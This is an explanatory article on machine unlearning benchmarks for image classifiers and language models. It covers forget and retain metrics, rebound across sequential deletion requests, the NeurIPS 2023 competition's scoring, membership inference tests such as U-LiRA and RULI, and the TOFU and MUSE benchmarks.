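# Benchmarks for machine unlearning and sequential evaluation protocols

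## What unlearning is and what a benchmark for it measures

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. A developer might want this for a language model that outputs a private person's address, or for an image classifier trained on photographs whose owner has since withdrawn them. Deleting the files does not change the model, because their influence is already in the numerical weights that produce its answers. An unlearning benchmark is a fixed set of data, questions and scoring rules for testing whether a method removes what it should and leaves the rest intact.

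### Why developers want it, and why they do not simply retrain

Privacy law motivated much of the early research. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, often called the right to be forgotten, and California's consumer privacy law includes a right of deletion. Regulators now press the makers of large models on such rights. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reported that ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had made or promised changes after the UK's Information Commissioner's Office urged them to improve their handling of personal data. The reported commitments do not mention unlearning, but the regulator also pointed to growing evidence that outsiders can extract training data from models, one of the risks unlearning addresses.

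Developers also face pressure over copyright. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), mentions the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, as well as a €15 million fine that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024 and that OpenAI later overturned in court. A developer may also want to remove knowledge to which nobody has a personal claim, such as information that would help someone make a biological weapon.

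A developer can remove withdrawn data by training a new model on everything else, but large language models learn from trillions of tokens (word fragments), so doing this for every request would be enormously expensive. A 2021 scheme called SISA reduces the cost by splitting the training data into shards, training a separate model on each, and retraining only the model whose shard contained the deleted item. The developer has to set this up before training starts, and Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, still judge it prohibitively expensive for large language models.

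Methods that adjust the existing weights take far less time. In *ICU-Bench*, a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) estimated that six such methods need between 20 seconds and about 14 minutes for one pass over a request to forget seven people.

### Sets, models and two standards of success

The *forget set* is the data or facts that the model should unlearn. The *retain set* is related data or facts that unlearning should preserve. The *original model* is the model before any unlearning, which has learned both. Researchers train a *reference model* without the forget set to show what successful unlearning would look like. Papers also call it the retrained model, the retain model or the gold standard.

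Unlearning can be held to an exact or an approximate standard. Let D be the full training data, F the forget set and R the rest of D. Let A be the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model and A(R) the reference model. *Exact unlearning* requires that the unlearned model have the same probability distribution as A(R). The definition uses distributions because training involves chance, so two reference models trained on the same data with different random seeds will differ somewhat. Xu and colleagues stress in their survey that giving the same answers to a finite list of prompts does not meet this standard. *Approximate unlearning* requires only similar statistics or similar behaviour. Most unlearning work on large language models is approximate, often without any mathematical guarantee, which is why it relies so heavily on benchmarks.

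The definitions fit requests that name particular records better than requests that name a fact, since the model may have learned the fact from documents that nobody can list. Many benchmarks avoid this problem by teaching the model the knowledge to be forgotten, typically about invented people. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu and colleagues avoid repeating the main training run by fine-tuning (briefly training further) two copies of an existing model. They train one on the synthetic forget and retain sets together to produce the original model, and the other on the retain set alone to produce the reference model.

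### Five baseline methods

Nearly every results table includes the same few methods. They adjust the model's *loss*, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct answer. L(F) is the average loss on the forget set, and L(R) is the average loss on the retain set.

- *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training and changes the weights so as to raise L(F). The loss has no upper limit and the retain set plays no part, so nothing in the objective tells the method when to stop.
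- *Gradient difference* minimises −L(F) + L(R): it raises the loss on the forget set while it continues ordinary training on the retain set.
- *KL regularisation* also raises L(F), but adds a penalty when the model's predictions on the retain set move away from those of an earlier copy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.
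- *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) compares the probability p of each forget-set answer with its probability p₀ under a frozen copy of the model, and minimises the average of (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where β is a setting. This quantity approaches zero as p falls, so the pressure fades once an answer has become unlikely.
- *Refusal training* pairs the forget-set questions with replies such as "I do not know the answer" and trains the model on these along with the retain set.

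Papers on NPO call the frozen copy a "reference model", but this is not the reference model A(R) defined above. Papers also differ on which earlier copy anchors the KL penalty. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), one of the first unlearning benchmarks for language models, used the original model, while Wang and colleagues used the model as it stood just before the current request. The two choices are the same when there is only one request. Over a long series, anchoring to the most recent model makes the penalty preserve any harm done by earlier requests.

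### Four measurements, each with a blind spot

*Forget accuracy* is the share of questions about the forget set that the model still answers correctly. A low score can mean that the model has unlearned the forget set or that it is broken. When Maini and colleagues asked one unlearned model about the future plans of an invented author, its reply no longer gave away the answer but trailed off into a useless "running running running". Researchers call such general breakdown *collapse*.

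In *ICU-Bench*, gradient ascent reduced one model's forget accuracy on image questions to 0.0% after ten requests. Its accuracy on the retain set was 17.0%, against 66.2% for an untouched copy. The questions were multiple choice, so random guessing would have got some right, and a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers. The sensible target for forget accuracy is therefore a reference model's score, which may be well above zero.

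A model that refuses every question about a person also scores zero, though its weights may still contain the knowledge. Researchers look for it with *recovery tests*, which train the model further, compress it or reword the questions to see whether the material returns.

*Retained accuracy* is the share of questions about the retain set that the model still answers correctly. A method that does nothing preserves it perfectly. Wang and colleagues report the untouched model's results beside those of the unlearning methods. At the hundredth request, one untouched model correctly answered 88.1% of the retained image questions, far more than any unlearned version of it, but also 89.1% of the questions about the people it should have forgotten.

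Reading the two figures together reveals both of these failures, but the retain set covers only a small part of what a model knows. *External utility* is the score on general tests unrelated to the benchmark's own data, commonly MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and VQAv2 (questions about photographs). In *FIT to Forget*, Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to process 300 unlearning requests on a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Its MMLU score ended at 24.4%, about what guessing among four options would give, while the reference model scored 66.0%. Its GSM8K score fell to zero, against 58.8% for the reference model.

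General tests can miss damage close to the forget set. After a single gradient-ascent request in *ICU-Bench*, one model scored 69.7% on VQAv2, slightly above its untouched copy's 69.3%, but its accuracy on the retained data had dropped by about ten points. Maini and colleagues similarly found that gradient difference sharply lowered scores on other invented authors, lowered scores on real authors less, and hardly changed scores on world facts.

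All three figures describe a model at one moment, but deletion requests keep coming. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) points out that repeated requests make the task harder because an error too small to notice in one round can build up over several. So a benchmark also needs to follow *behaviour across stages*, where a stage is the point after a request, or a group of requests, at which researchers test the model.

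How far a first-stage result can mislead is visible in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), which followed three settings through four requests to forget news text. One was SimNPO, a variant of NPO. The others added an extra training term meant to keep forgotten and retained material apart inside the model, at full or reduced strength. The scores for retained knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1, were these:

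| Setting | After request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 | After request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| SimNPO with the extra term, reduced strength | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 |
| SimNPO with the extra term, full strength | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |

The setting that looked worst after one request was the best after four. However, its forgetting score fell from 0.839 to 0.604 over the same stages, while plain SimNPO's rose from 0.556 to 1.000.

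### Notation for a sequence, and a table to read it by

Let M₀ be the original model, Fₜ the forget set of request t, and U the unlearning method. Then

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, Fₜ).

Each request is therefore applied to the model produced by the previous one, with all its accumulated damage. At stage t, Fₜ is the *current forget set*, and F₁ to Fₜ₋₁ together form the *historical forget set*. A strict comparison would need a new reference model at every stage, trained without any of the data deleted so far, so 300 requests would require 300 reference models.

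In this invented example, a model has learned about thirty fictitious patients, and the developer receives three requests, each to forget ten of them. After each request, the developer asks the same number of four-option questions about each group. Guessing would get about 25% right. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Questions about | Original model | After request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 |
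|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (request 1) | 92 | 27 | 41 | 58 |
| Group B (request 2) | 90 | – | 30 | 36 |
| Group C (request 3) | 91 | – | – | 28 |
| Retain set | 91 | 88 | 85 | 79 |

Each row follows one group over time. Accuracy on group A drops to guessing level after its own request, then climbs to 41 and 58, although nobody has trained the model on those patients again. *Rebound* is a rise in accuracy on material that an earlier request had removed. On the retain set, the concern is a fall in accuracy, and the bottom row shows a total loss of twelve points.

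Each column compares the groups at one stage. In the last column the scores are 58, 36 and 28, so the patients who asked first now have the least protection. A developer who tested only the current forget set would see 27, then 30, then 28, and conclude that every request had succeeded.

The dashes follow the layout of Wang and colleagues, who leave a group's cells empty until its unlearning request has arrived. If the benchmark's designers planted the data, they could fill in these cells too. The model should still know group C until that group's request arrives, so an earlier drop in the group's score would be collateral damage.

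Wang and colleagues measure rebound by subtracting accuracy on the historical forget set at the previous checkpoint from accuracy at the current one, counting any negative result as zero. In the invented table, the historical forget set after request 2 is group A alone, at 41. After request 3 it is groups A and B, with an average of 47. The formula gives a rebound of 6 points, although group A rose by 17, because the average now includes group B, whose accuracy is lower. If group B had fallen to 24, the average would have stayed at 41 and the formula would have shown no rebound, so it is safer to publish the full table.

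It also needs the retain row. If group A's accuracy had fallen from 27 to 9 to 0, its row would look like lasting forgetting, and only an accompanying fall in retained accuracy would show that the model had collapsed.

Rebound also occurs outside invented tables. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) reports a test with three deletion requests in a row. In one version, the requests removed sentences about individual Harry Potter characters. Models trained using gradient ascent with a KL penalty tended to relearn what earlier requests had removed, and they lost much of their general language ability. *Forgetting-MarI* proposes a competing method, but Wang and colleagues, who tested other people's methods, also saw partial rebounds under KL regularisation.

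## 2015 to 2023: image classifiers judged against a retrained model

Researchers first developed tests for unlearning on models small enough to retrain, mostly image classifiers. A classifier gives each image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck", so it is easy to score. With a dataset like CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, a research group can train hundreds of reference models.

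### Two early schemes that avoid full retraining

In 2015, Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* gave several reasons why a system might need to forget, including privacy and security. An attacker can weaken an anomaly detector (a program that flags unusual activity) by planting false examples in its training data, and the detector stays weakened until it forgets them. Cao and Yang's method relies on converting the learning system into a form that allows incremental updates, which developers can do for most systems, as Lehigh Engineering's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations* explains. The converted system keeps a few sums over the training data and computes the model from them.

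A simple spam filter, for example, needs only counts of how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. To forget one email, the developer subtracts its words from the counts and recomputes the filter. This produces the same filter as training without that email.

A neural network has no such sums, because each training step depends on the weights left by all the earlier steps. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) instead used SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which trains a separate model on each shard of the data and combines the models' predictions to label a new image. To reduce retraining further, the developer adds each shard's data slice by slice and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. When someone withdraws an example, the developer returns to the copy saved just before that example's slice was added and retrains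 only that model from there, without the example.

The other models never saw the example, so the whole system has the same probability distribution as one trained without it, which makes SISA exact. With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining at most a twentieth of the system. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Twenty randomly chosen deletions carried out together would affect about 64% of the shards on average, and sixty about 95%. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, add that each shard must be large enough to train an accurate model, and that running many large models for every prediction takes a lot of computation. Cianfarani and Cohen note in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) that the guarantee also fails when people choose their deletions after seeing the model's earlier outputs.

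Both schemes produce the retrained model by construction. To test approximate methods, researchers retrain a model anyway, at least in the laboratory, and measure how far the unlearned model is from the retrained one.

### Accuracy and the gap to the reference model

Let Mᵤ be the unlearned model and Mᵣ the reference model, trained on the retain set R alone. T is a test set of images that neither model has trained on. For any set S of labelled images,

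Acc(S, M) = (images in S that M labels correctly) / (all images in S).

Papers usually report three values for the unlearned model:

- forget accuracy, Acc(F, Mᵤ)
- retained accuracy, Acc(R, Mᵤ)
- test accuracy, Acc(T, Mᵤ)

For each set S, the accuracy gap between the unlearned model Mᵤ and the reference model Mᵣ is |Acc(S, Mᵤ) − Acc(S, Mᵣ)|, and a smaller gap is better. Some papers average the three gaps into a single score.

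The target for forget accuracy is rarely zero. Suppose a developer deletes 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs from a training set that still contains thousands of others. The reference model, trained only on the remaining photographs, still learns what cats and dogs look like and labels 900 of the deleted ones correctly, so the target is 90%.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Gap to the reference model |
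|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99% | 9 points |
| Unlearned with method A | 91% | 1 point |
| Unlearned with method B | 0% | 90 points |
| Reference model | 90% | 0 points |

Method B is the worst of the three, although it looks the most thorough. To mislabel all 1,000 photographs, a model must treat them differently from other photographs of cats and dogs, so it still carries information about them, and an observer could identify them by their wrong labels. Zero accuracy is the right target when the developer deletes a whole class, because a model trained without any photographs of cats would not have learned to answer "cat".

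The retrained model's accuracy on the forget set also depends on which images people withdraw, and test accuracy is a poor substitute for it. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) trained an age classifier that scored 96.4% on its test set. A reference model scored 85.6% on the forget set, whose faces came from just two of the ten age groups. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, where they used images that classifiers tend to memorise. Their retrained CIFAR-10 model labelled 90.7% of test images and 59.5% of the forget set correctly.

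The accuracy gap takes little computation and is still used. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rank its method against others on three image datasets. But the measure is coarse, because two models can both score 90% and be wrong about different images, and a correct label counts the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%.

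Some researchers have instead measured the distance between the weights of the two models. Hayes and colleagues point out that this distance is hard to interpret, because reordering the units inside a network changes its weights a great deal without changing any of its outputs. Another measure is relearning time, the number of passes over the forget set that the unlearned model needs to learn it again. If it needs far fewer passes than a model that never saw the data, it had retained some information from the forget set.

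### Membership inference

Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. A *membership inference attack* uses this to guess whether a given example was in the training data. To test unlearning, the attacker tries to distinguish examples that the model learned and then unlearned from examples that it never learned. If the attacker does no better than chance, the unlearning has hidden the difference, at least from that attacker.

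The simplest version needs only the unlearned model. The tester records its loss on half of the forget set and on an equal number of test images, trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart, and applies that classifier to the other halves. With equal groups,

attack accuracy = (forget images identified + test images identified) / (all images tried),

and guessing gives 50%. The forget set and the test set may differ for reasons unrelated to training, as they did in the age data, so an attack may exceed 50% even on a reference model. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore use the difference between attack accuracy on the unlearned model and on the reference model.

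An attacker's average success rate can look harmless even when the attacker is certain about a few people. Privacy researchers therefore also report the *true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate*, which is the share of unlearned examples the attacker correctly identifies while wrongly flagging only 1% of examples that were never in the training data. Random guessing would score 1%.

### The NeurIPS 2023 competition

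The largest test of the comparison with retraining was a public competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It ran on Kaggle from September to November 2023 and drew 1,923 submissions from 1,121 teams, according to its organisers, Triantafillou and colleagues.

Entrants had to unlearn part of the age classifier's training data, as though some of the people photographed had asked for deletion. The forget set was about 2% of the training images, and each person's photographs were either all in it or all outside it. Teams submitted code without seeing the photographs or the models. Each entry had to process 512 copies of the model within eight hours, which is less than a minute per copy. The organisers set this limit at roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes.

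The score started from a formal version of approximate unlearning. A method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set B of possible models,

Pr[Mᵣ ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Mᵤ ∈ B] + δ, and

Pr[Mᵤ ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Mᵣ ∈ B] + δ.

When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. The larger ε is, the easier it may be to tell an unlearned model from a reference model. The organisers fixed δ at a small value and estimated ε separately for every image in the forget set:

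1. They ran the entry 512 times with different random seeds, always from the same original model, and trained 512 reference models.
2. They gave the image to all 1,024 models and noted the probability p that each assigned to the correct age group, rescaled as log(p / (1 − p)). This produced two groups of 512 numbers.
3. They tried many rules for telling the groups apart. Some used a single cut-off, and others used two cut-offs enclosing the narrower group. For each rule they found a, the share of unlearned models it mistook for reference models, and b, the share of reference models it mistook for unlearned ones.
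4. They computed ε = max{ log((1 − δ − a)/b), log((1 − δ − b)/a) } for each rule and kept the largest value, because unlearning has to withstand the strongest attack.
5. They converted ε into points, halving the points for each further step of 0.5, and averaged the points over the forget set. The result is the forgetting quality, Q.

If the best rule is wrong half the time in both directions, ε is close to 0 and the image earns full points. If it is wrong only 10% of the time in both directions, ε is about log 9, or 2.2. That is four steps up, so the image earns a sixteenth of the points. To penalise methods that damaged the model, the organisers calculated

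final score = Q × Acc(R, Mᵤ)/Acc(R, Mᵣ) × Acc(T, Mᵤ)/Acc(T, Mᵣ).

Most entries first erased information from the model and then repaired the damage. The entry called Fanchuan pushed the model's predictions for the forget set towards equal probabilities for all age groups, then alternated between training it to separate forgotten from retained images and training it normally on the retain set. Another, called Sebastian, reset the 99% of weights in the main layers that were closest to zero, then trained the network again on the retain set. It had the highest forgetting quality of any entry, but the accuracy penalty also lowered its score the most.

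After the competition, the organisers tested seven of the top eight entries more thoroughly, with 1,024 models of each kind and repeated runs. Several beat five published methods on both forgetting quality and final score. The comparison favoured the entrants, who had spent weeks improving their code against a public leaderboard for this score, although the organisers also tuned the published methods to it. On a dataset of handwritten characters, with only light tuning, some entries still led, but others fell behind a simple older method that trains the model on random labels for the forget set. The organisers found no setting that worked well for Fanchuan.

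The competition also gave a reason to distrust the accuracy gap, since methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting quality. The gap does detect the crudest failure. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set left forget accuracy at 93.6%, eight points above the reference model, and also had the lowest forgetting quality.

The better measure takes a lot of compute. The most careful version used more than 20,000 reference models, in 20 fresh sets of 1,024. Versions that needed less compute mostly preserved the ranking, although the least demanding one, which the competition had used, underrated Fanchuan. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an approximate method is pointless if checking it takes more compute than retraining.

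### People whom the averages hide

The competition scored each image separately but averaged the scores. Some images had an ε near the maximum whichever entry or published method the organisers tested afterwards. Hayes and colleagues made such cases their main objection to the simpler membership tests, which use one decision rule for every example.

Applying one rule to every photograph can miss differences between the models. In an invented example, the reference model gives the correct label a probability of 95% for a typical cat photograph and 20% for an odd one, while the unlearned model gives 85% and 30%. Both average 57.5%, and no single cut-off separates the models on both photographs. An attacker who knows what to expect for each photograph can use cut-offs of 90% for the first and 25% for the second, and correctly identify the model both times.

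Hayes and colleagues built such an attacker, U-LiRA, by adapting an existing membership attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many shadow models that imitate the target. For each image, some shadow models were trained on it and then unlearned it, and others were never trained on it. The attacker fits a bell curve to the rescaled probabilities from each group and checks which curve makes the target model's output more likely.

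The main experiment used 256 classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. Each unlearning method was run on 40 different forget sets per classifier, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. Every forget set held 200 images from one class. Half of the models were shadow models and half were targets, with 128 shadow models of each kind per image.

Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best of the simpler attacks were both right more than 78% of the time. Against the two strongest unlearning methods, the simpler attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which would normally count as nearly successful unlearning, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the simpler attack's. The simpler attack ranked the methods in much the same order as U-LiRA, so it may be good enough for choosing between them, even though it overstates the protection they give.

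Every unlearning method also increased the exposure of some images in the forget set. The two strongest methods increased it for more than half of the images in the retain set, and the figure for NegGrad+, a weighted form of gradient difference, was nearly 70%. Hayes and colleagues suggest that further training on the retain set makes the model overfit it. A follow-up on Google's PaLM 2 language model showed that stopping unlearning too late is also harmful. Random strings were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning, but by the tenth the attack worked as well as it had at the start, because the model then assigned the strings such low probability that this alone identified them.

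Naderloui and colleagues took the objection further with a test called RULI. They argued that randomly chosen forget sets consist mostly of images that were never at much risk. They used LiRA to find the images that a classifier had memorised most strongly, mixed 600 of these "vulnerable" images with 600 well-protected ones, and measured the attack on the vulnerable ones alone. For CIFAR-10 the results were these:

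| Method | Attack on random images | Attack on vulnerable images | Forget accuracy gap, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse (removes small weights, then fine-tunes) | 1% | 1.9% | 4 points |
| SCRUB (moves predictions on the forget set away from the original model's) | 3% | 8.5% | 7.5 points |
| GA+ (gradient ascent, then fine-tuning on the retain set) | 7% | 22.8% | 7.75 points |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 18.5% | 15.5 points |

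The attack columns give the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. SCRUB and GA+ have almost the same accuracy gap, but the attacker identifies more than twice as many vulnerable images after GA+ as after SCRUB.

Most of the increase comes from the choice of images. In a separate comparison averaged over ten runs, U-LiRA identified 1.1% of random images from one class after SCRUB. Switching to vulnerable images raised this to 8.6%, and also using RULI's own attack raised it to 11.8%. On the random images, RULI's attack identified only 1.7%. The high figures therefore apply to the people most at risk, and a typical request would leak less. Those people still matter a good deal because the right to deletion belongs to each individual.

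RULI also tests privacy and efficacy separately, whereas U-LiRA combines them. The privacy test measures whether an attacker with access only to the unlearned model can tell a deleted image from one that was never in the training data. The efficacy test measures whether the model's output on a deleted image differs from that of a retrained reference model. The results can differ because unlearning also changes the model's output on images it wasn't trained on. After ℓ1-sparse unlearning, the privacy attacker was right 54.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the efficacy test distinguished the unlearned model from the retrained one 81.1% of the time.

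Overall accuracy on the retain set hid damage in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the four methods kept between 94% and 98% accuracy on the whole retain set, but on the vulnerable images within it, SCRUB scored 70.1% and ℓ1-sparse 45.1%, compared with 96.2% for the retrained model. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would miss that the model had lost many of the unusual examples it was supposed to retain.

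Both attacks require knowledge of the training procedure and the ability to train shadow models on similar data. Hayes and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic for most outsiders, but argue that privacy tests should approximate the strongest possible attacker. A developer auditing its own model meets both requirements. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, which RULI reduces by using each shadow model for many images at once.

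### Leakage that exact retraining does not prevent

By 2025 there were many such attacks, and each paper tended to test its own under favourable conditions. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced PrivUB, a benchmark that compares them under the same conditions. It covers 21 attacks and defences, ten unlearning methods and eleven datasets of images and text. Besides membership inference, it includes recovery tests and attacks that reconstruct the deleted data.

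RULI's attacker sees only the final model. Qian and colleagues also considered an attacker who can query the model both before and after the deletion. They found that comparing the two models can reveal what the developer removed, even when the developer retrains from scratch, which is the usual standard for perfect unlearning. Using only the two models' labels, the attacker was right about membership 93.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, 81.3% on chest X-rays and 68.0% on photographs of celebrities. A basic attack on the original model alone did little better than guessing.

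The same comparison can expose the content of the deleted images. One attack used the probabilities from both models to rebuild CIFAR-10 images with a similarity of 0.97 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. A baseline attack without access to the second model reached 0.64.

When Qian and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training data and retrained the model, many of the retained images became easier to identify as training data. Retraining can therefore cause the same kind of harm to the retain set that Hayes and colleagues saw with approximate methods.

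The threat from the before-and-after attack depends on who can access the old model. Naderloui and colleagues consider it more realistic that outsiders see only the final version. That would be true if the developer unlearned the data before releasing anything. It would not be true for a public service that handles unlearning requests after launch, since any user could have saved its earlier answers, or for a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The defences that Qian and colleagues tried gave only limited protection.

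## 2024: the first benchmarks for language models

Large language models are too expensive to retrain for every test, so researchers cannot repeat the comparison they used for image classifiers. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) add in *RWKU* that the training text of most open models is not available, so researchers often cannot tell which data to leave out when retraining.

Four benchmarks from the first seven months of 2024 differ in whether they use a reference model. TOFU and MUSE train an existing model on new text, so that a second copy, trained without part of that text, can serve as the reference. WMDP and RWKU test knowledge the model already has and use no reference model.

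### A reference model built from invented authors

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote about 200 fictitious authors, with 20 pairs each. In an early trial with a loose prompt, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and repeatedly used words like "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers" in their book titles. Such patterns could let a model guess answers about an author it had not been trained on. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

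They then fine-tuned two models on all 4,000 pairs. They scored the answers by *ROUGE-L recall*, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. The larger model, Llama-2-7B, scored 0.36 before fine-tuning and 0.98 afterwards. The model could not have known the authors before fine-tuning, so it presumably scored 0.36 because full-sentence answers repeat words from the question.

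The three forget sets cover 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors (2, 10 and 20 people). For each set, Maini and colleagues made a reference model by fine-tuning the same base model on only the remaining authors. They also required that the compute used for unlearning grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set. Without this limit, a team could train the reference model instead of unlearning, which takes little compute here but would be impractical for a real deletion request.

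**The truth ratio.** A model may stop giving an answer but still assign it a higher probability than the alternatives. To detect this, Maini and colleagues examined the model's probabilities as well as its written answers. For each question q, GPT-4 paraphrased the correct answer as ã and wrote five wrong answers in a similar form. If the paraphrase gives an author's genre as historical fiction, a wrong answer might give it as romance. The paraphrase is necessary because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

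The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers look unlikely whatever they say. Raising the probability to the power 1/|a|, where |a| is the number of tokens, turns it into an average per token. The truth ratio is

R = (average of P(â | q)^(1/|â|) over the five wrong answers â) / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|).

Suppose the paraphrase has five tokens and a probability of 0.168. Its average probability per token is 0.168^(1/5), or 0.70. If the wrong answers average 0.07, then R = 0.1, and the model assigns the true answer a much higher probability per token than the wrong ones. If unlearning changes the two averages to 0.30 and 0.27, then R = 0.9, and the gap has almost gone. The target is the set of values that the reference model produces, rather than exactly 1, because a model that was never trained on text about the author may still assign some answers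 a higher probability than others.

**Forget Quality.** Computing R for every forget-set question gives one list of values for the unlearned model and one for the reference model. Maini and colleagues compare the lists using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F_U(x) be the share of the unlearned model's values that are no greater than x, and F_R(x) the same share for the reference model. The test finds the largest gap between the two,

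D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|,

and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution. With n questions per model, the formula in the TOFU paper simplifies to

p = 2 · exp(−nD²),

with an upper limit of 1. This p-value is the Forget Quality. A value below 0.05 conventionally means that the test can tell the models apart, so the unlearning has failed.

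The 1% forget set has 40 questions. If 28 of the unlearned model's truth ratios are below 0.6 but only 16 of the reference model's are, the shares are 0.70 and 0.40. If this is the largest gap between the two distributions, D = 0.30 and p = 2 · exp(−40 × 0.09) = 0.055, which barely passes. On the 10% forget set, which has 400 questions, the same gap gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and only a gap below about 0.10 would pass. Forget Quality scores for different forget sets are therefore not comparable.

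The test can also miss a person the model has not forgotten at all. Suppose a method makes the model match the reference model perfectly on 19 of 20 authors but leaves the last one untouched. That author accounts for 20 of the 400 questions, so D cannot exceed 0.05, and the p-value is at least about 0.7. The NeurIPS competition tested every photograph separately with hundreds of models, but Maini and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation for language models.

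They checked that the measure works in clear cases. Comparisons on forgotten authors between reference models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the authors gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. Comparing the original model with the reference model on the 10% forget set gave a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

**Model Utility.** The third score combines nine numbers. Maini and colleagues test the model on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on general world facts. For each set they record the probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE-L recall, and 1 − R (or zero if that is negative). They then take the harmonic mean,

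Model Utility = 9 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₉).

If eight of the numbers are 0.8 and one is 0.1, their harmonic mean is 9 / (10 + 10) = 0.45, while the ordinary average would be 0.72. One badly damaged ability thus lowers the score a lot. Because the nine numbers cover both the retain set and outside knowledge, Model Utility mixes retained accuracy with external utility.

Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL regularisation and refusal training. On the 1% forget set, the methods did little harm to Model Utility, but none reached a Forget Quality of 0.05, even when the researchers doubled the training from five passes to ten. On the larger forget sets, some models reached high Forget Quality but were unusable. Forget Quality means little unless Model Utility is also high, because a model that produces gibberish can give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities,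 and its truth ratios may then resemble those of the reference model.

Other methods soon did better. By June 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a Forget Quality of 0.99 on the 1% forget set, almost the maximum. On the two larger sets, its method had ROUGE scores close to the retrained model's, while competing methods scored far lower because their answers were mostly nonsense.

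TOFU is still widely used, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for language models. Researchers have kept its fictitious authors but often changed the scoring. Cai and colleagues score removal of memorised material, similarity to the reference model under membership attacks, and utility separately, then combine the scores in a harmonic mean. The reference model scores only 0.35 for removal. Gradient difference scores 0.99 for removal but 0.00 on the membership test, so its combined score is also 0.00. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu and colleagues built the reference model for their own benchmark the way TOFU does, but they objected to TOFU's reliance on paraphrased answers and its use of different measures for the forget and retain sets.

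### Real text, with recitation and knowledge measured separately

TOFU tests knowledge of facts, but a newspaper or novelist may care more about whether a model can recite their text. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from published writing. One part uses BBC news articles from after August 2023, which are newer than the base model, Llama-2-7B. Lee and colleagues randomly split the articles into a forget set, a retain set and a held-out set that no model trains on. The other part uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and articles from a fan-written encyclopedia about them as the retain set. Its base model had not trained on the novels.

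Lee and colleagues made the original and reference models in the same way as in TOFU. Four measures apply to a single request:

- *Verbatim memorisation*: the tester gives the model the opening of a forget-set passage and compares its continuation with the real one. The score is a version of ROUGE-L that also penalises extra text.
- *Knowledge memorisation*: the model answers questions that GPT-4 wrote from the forget-set passages, and the tester compares its answers with the correct ones, again by ROUGE.
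- *Privacy leakage*: a membership inference attack tries to tell forget-set passages from held-out ones.
- *Utility preservation*: the model answers questions about the retain set. In the terms used here, this is retained accuracy, not external utility.

The membership attack, called Min-K% Prob, judges how familiar a passage is from the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. Let AUC be the chance that a random forget-set passage looks less familiar than a random held-out passage. It should be about 0.5 for a model that has seen neither, and it was 0.47 for the news reference model. Lee and colleagues define

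privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference model) / (AUC of reference model).

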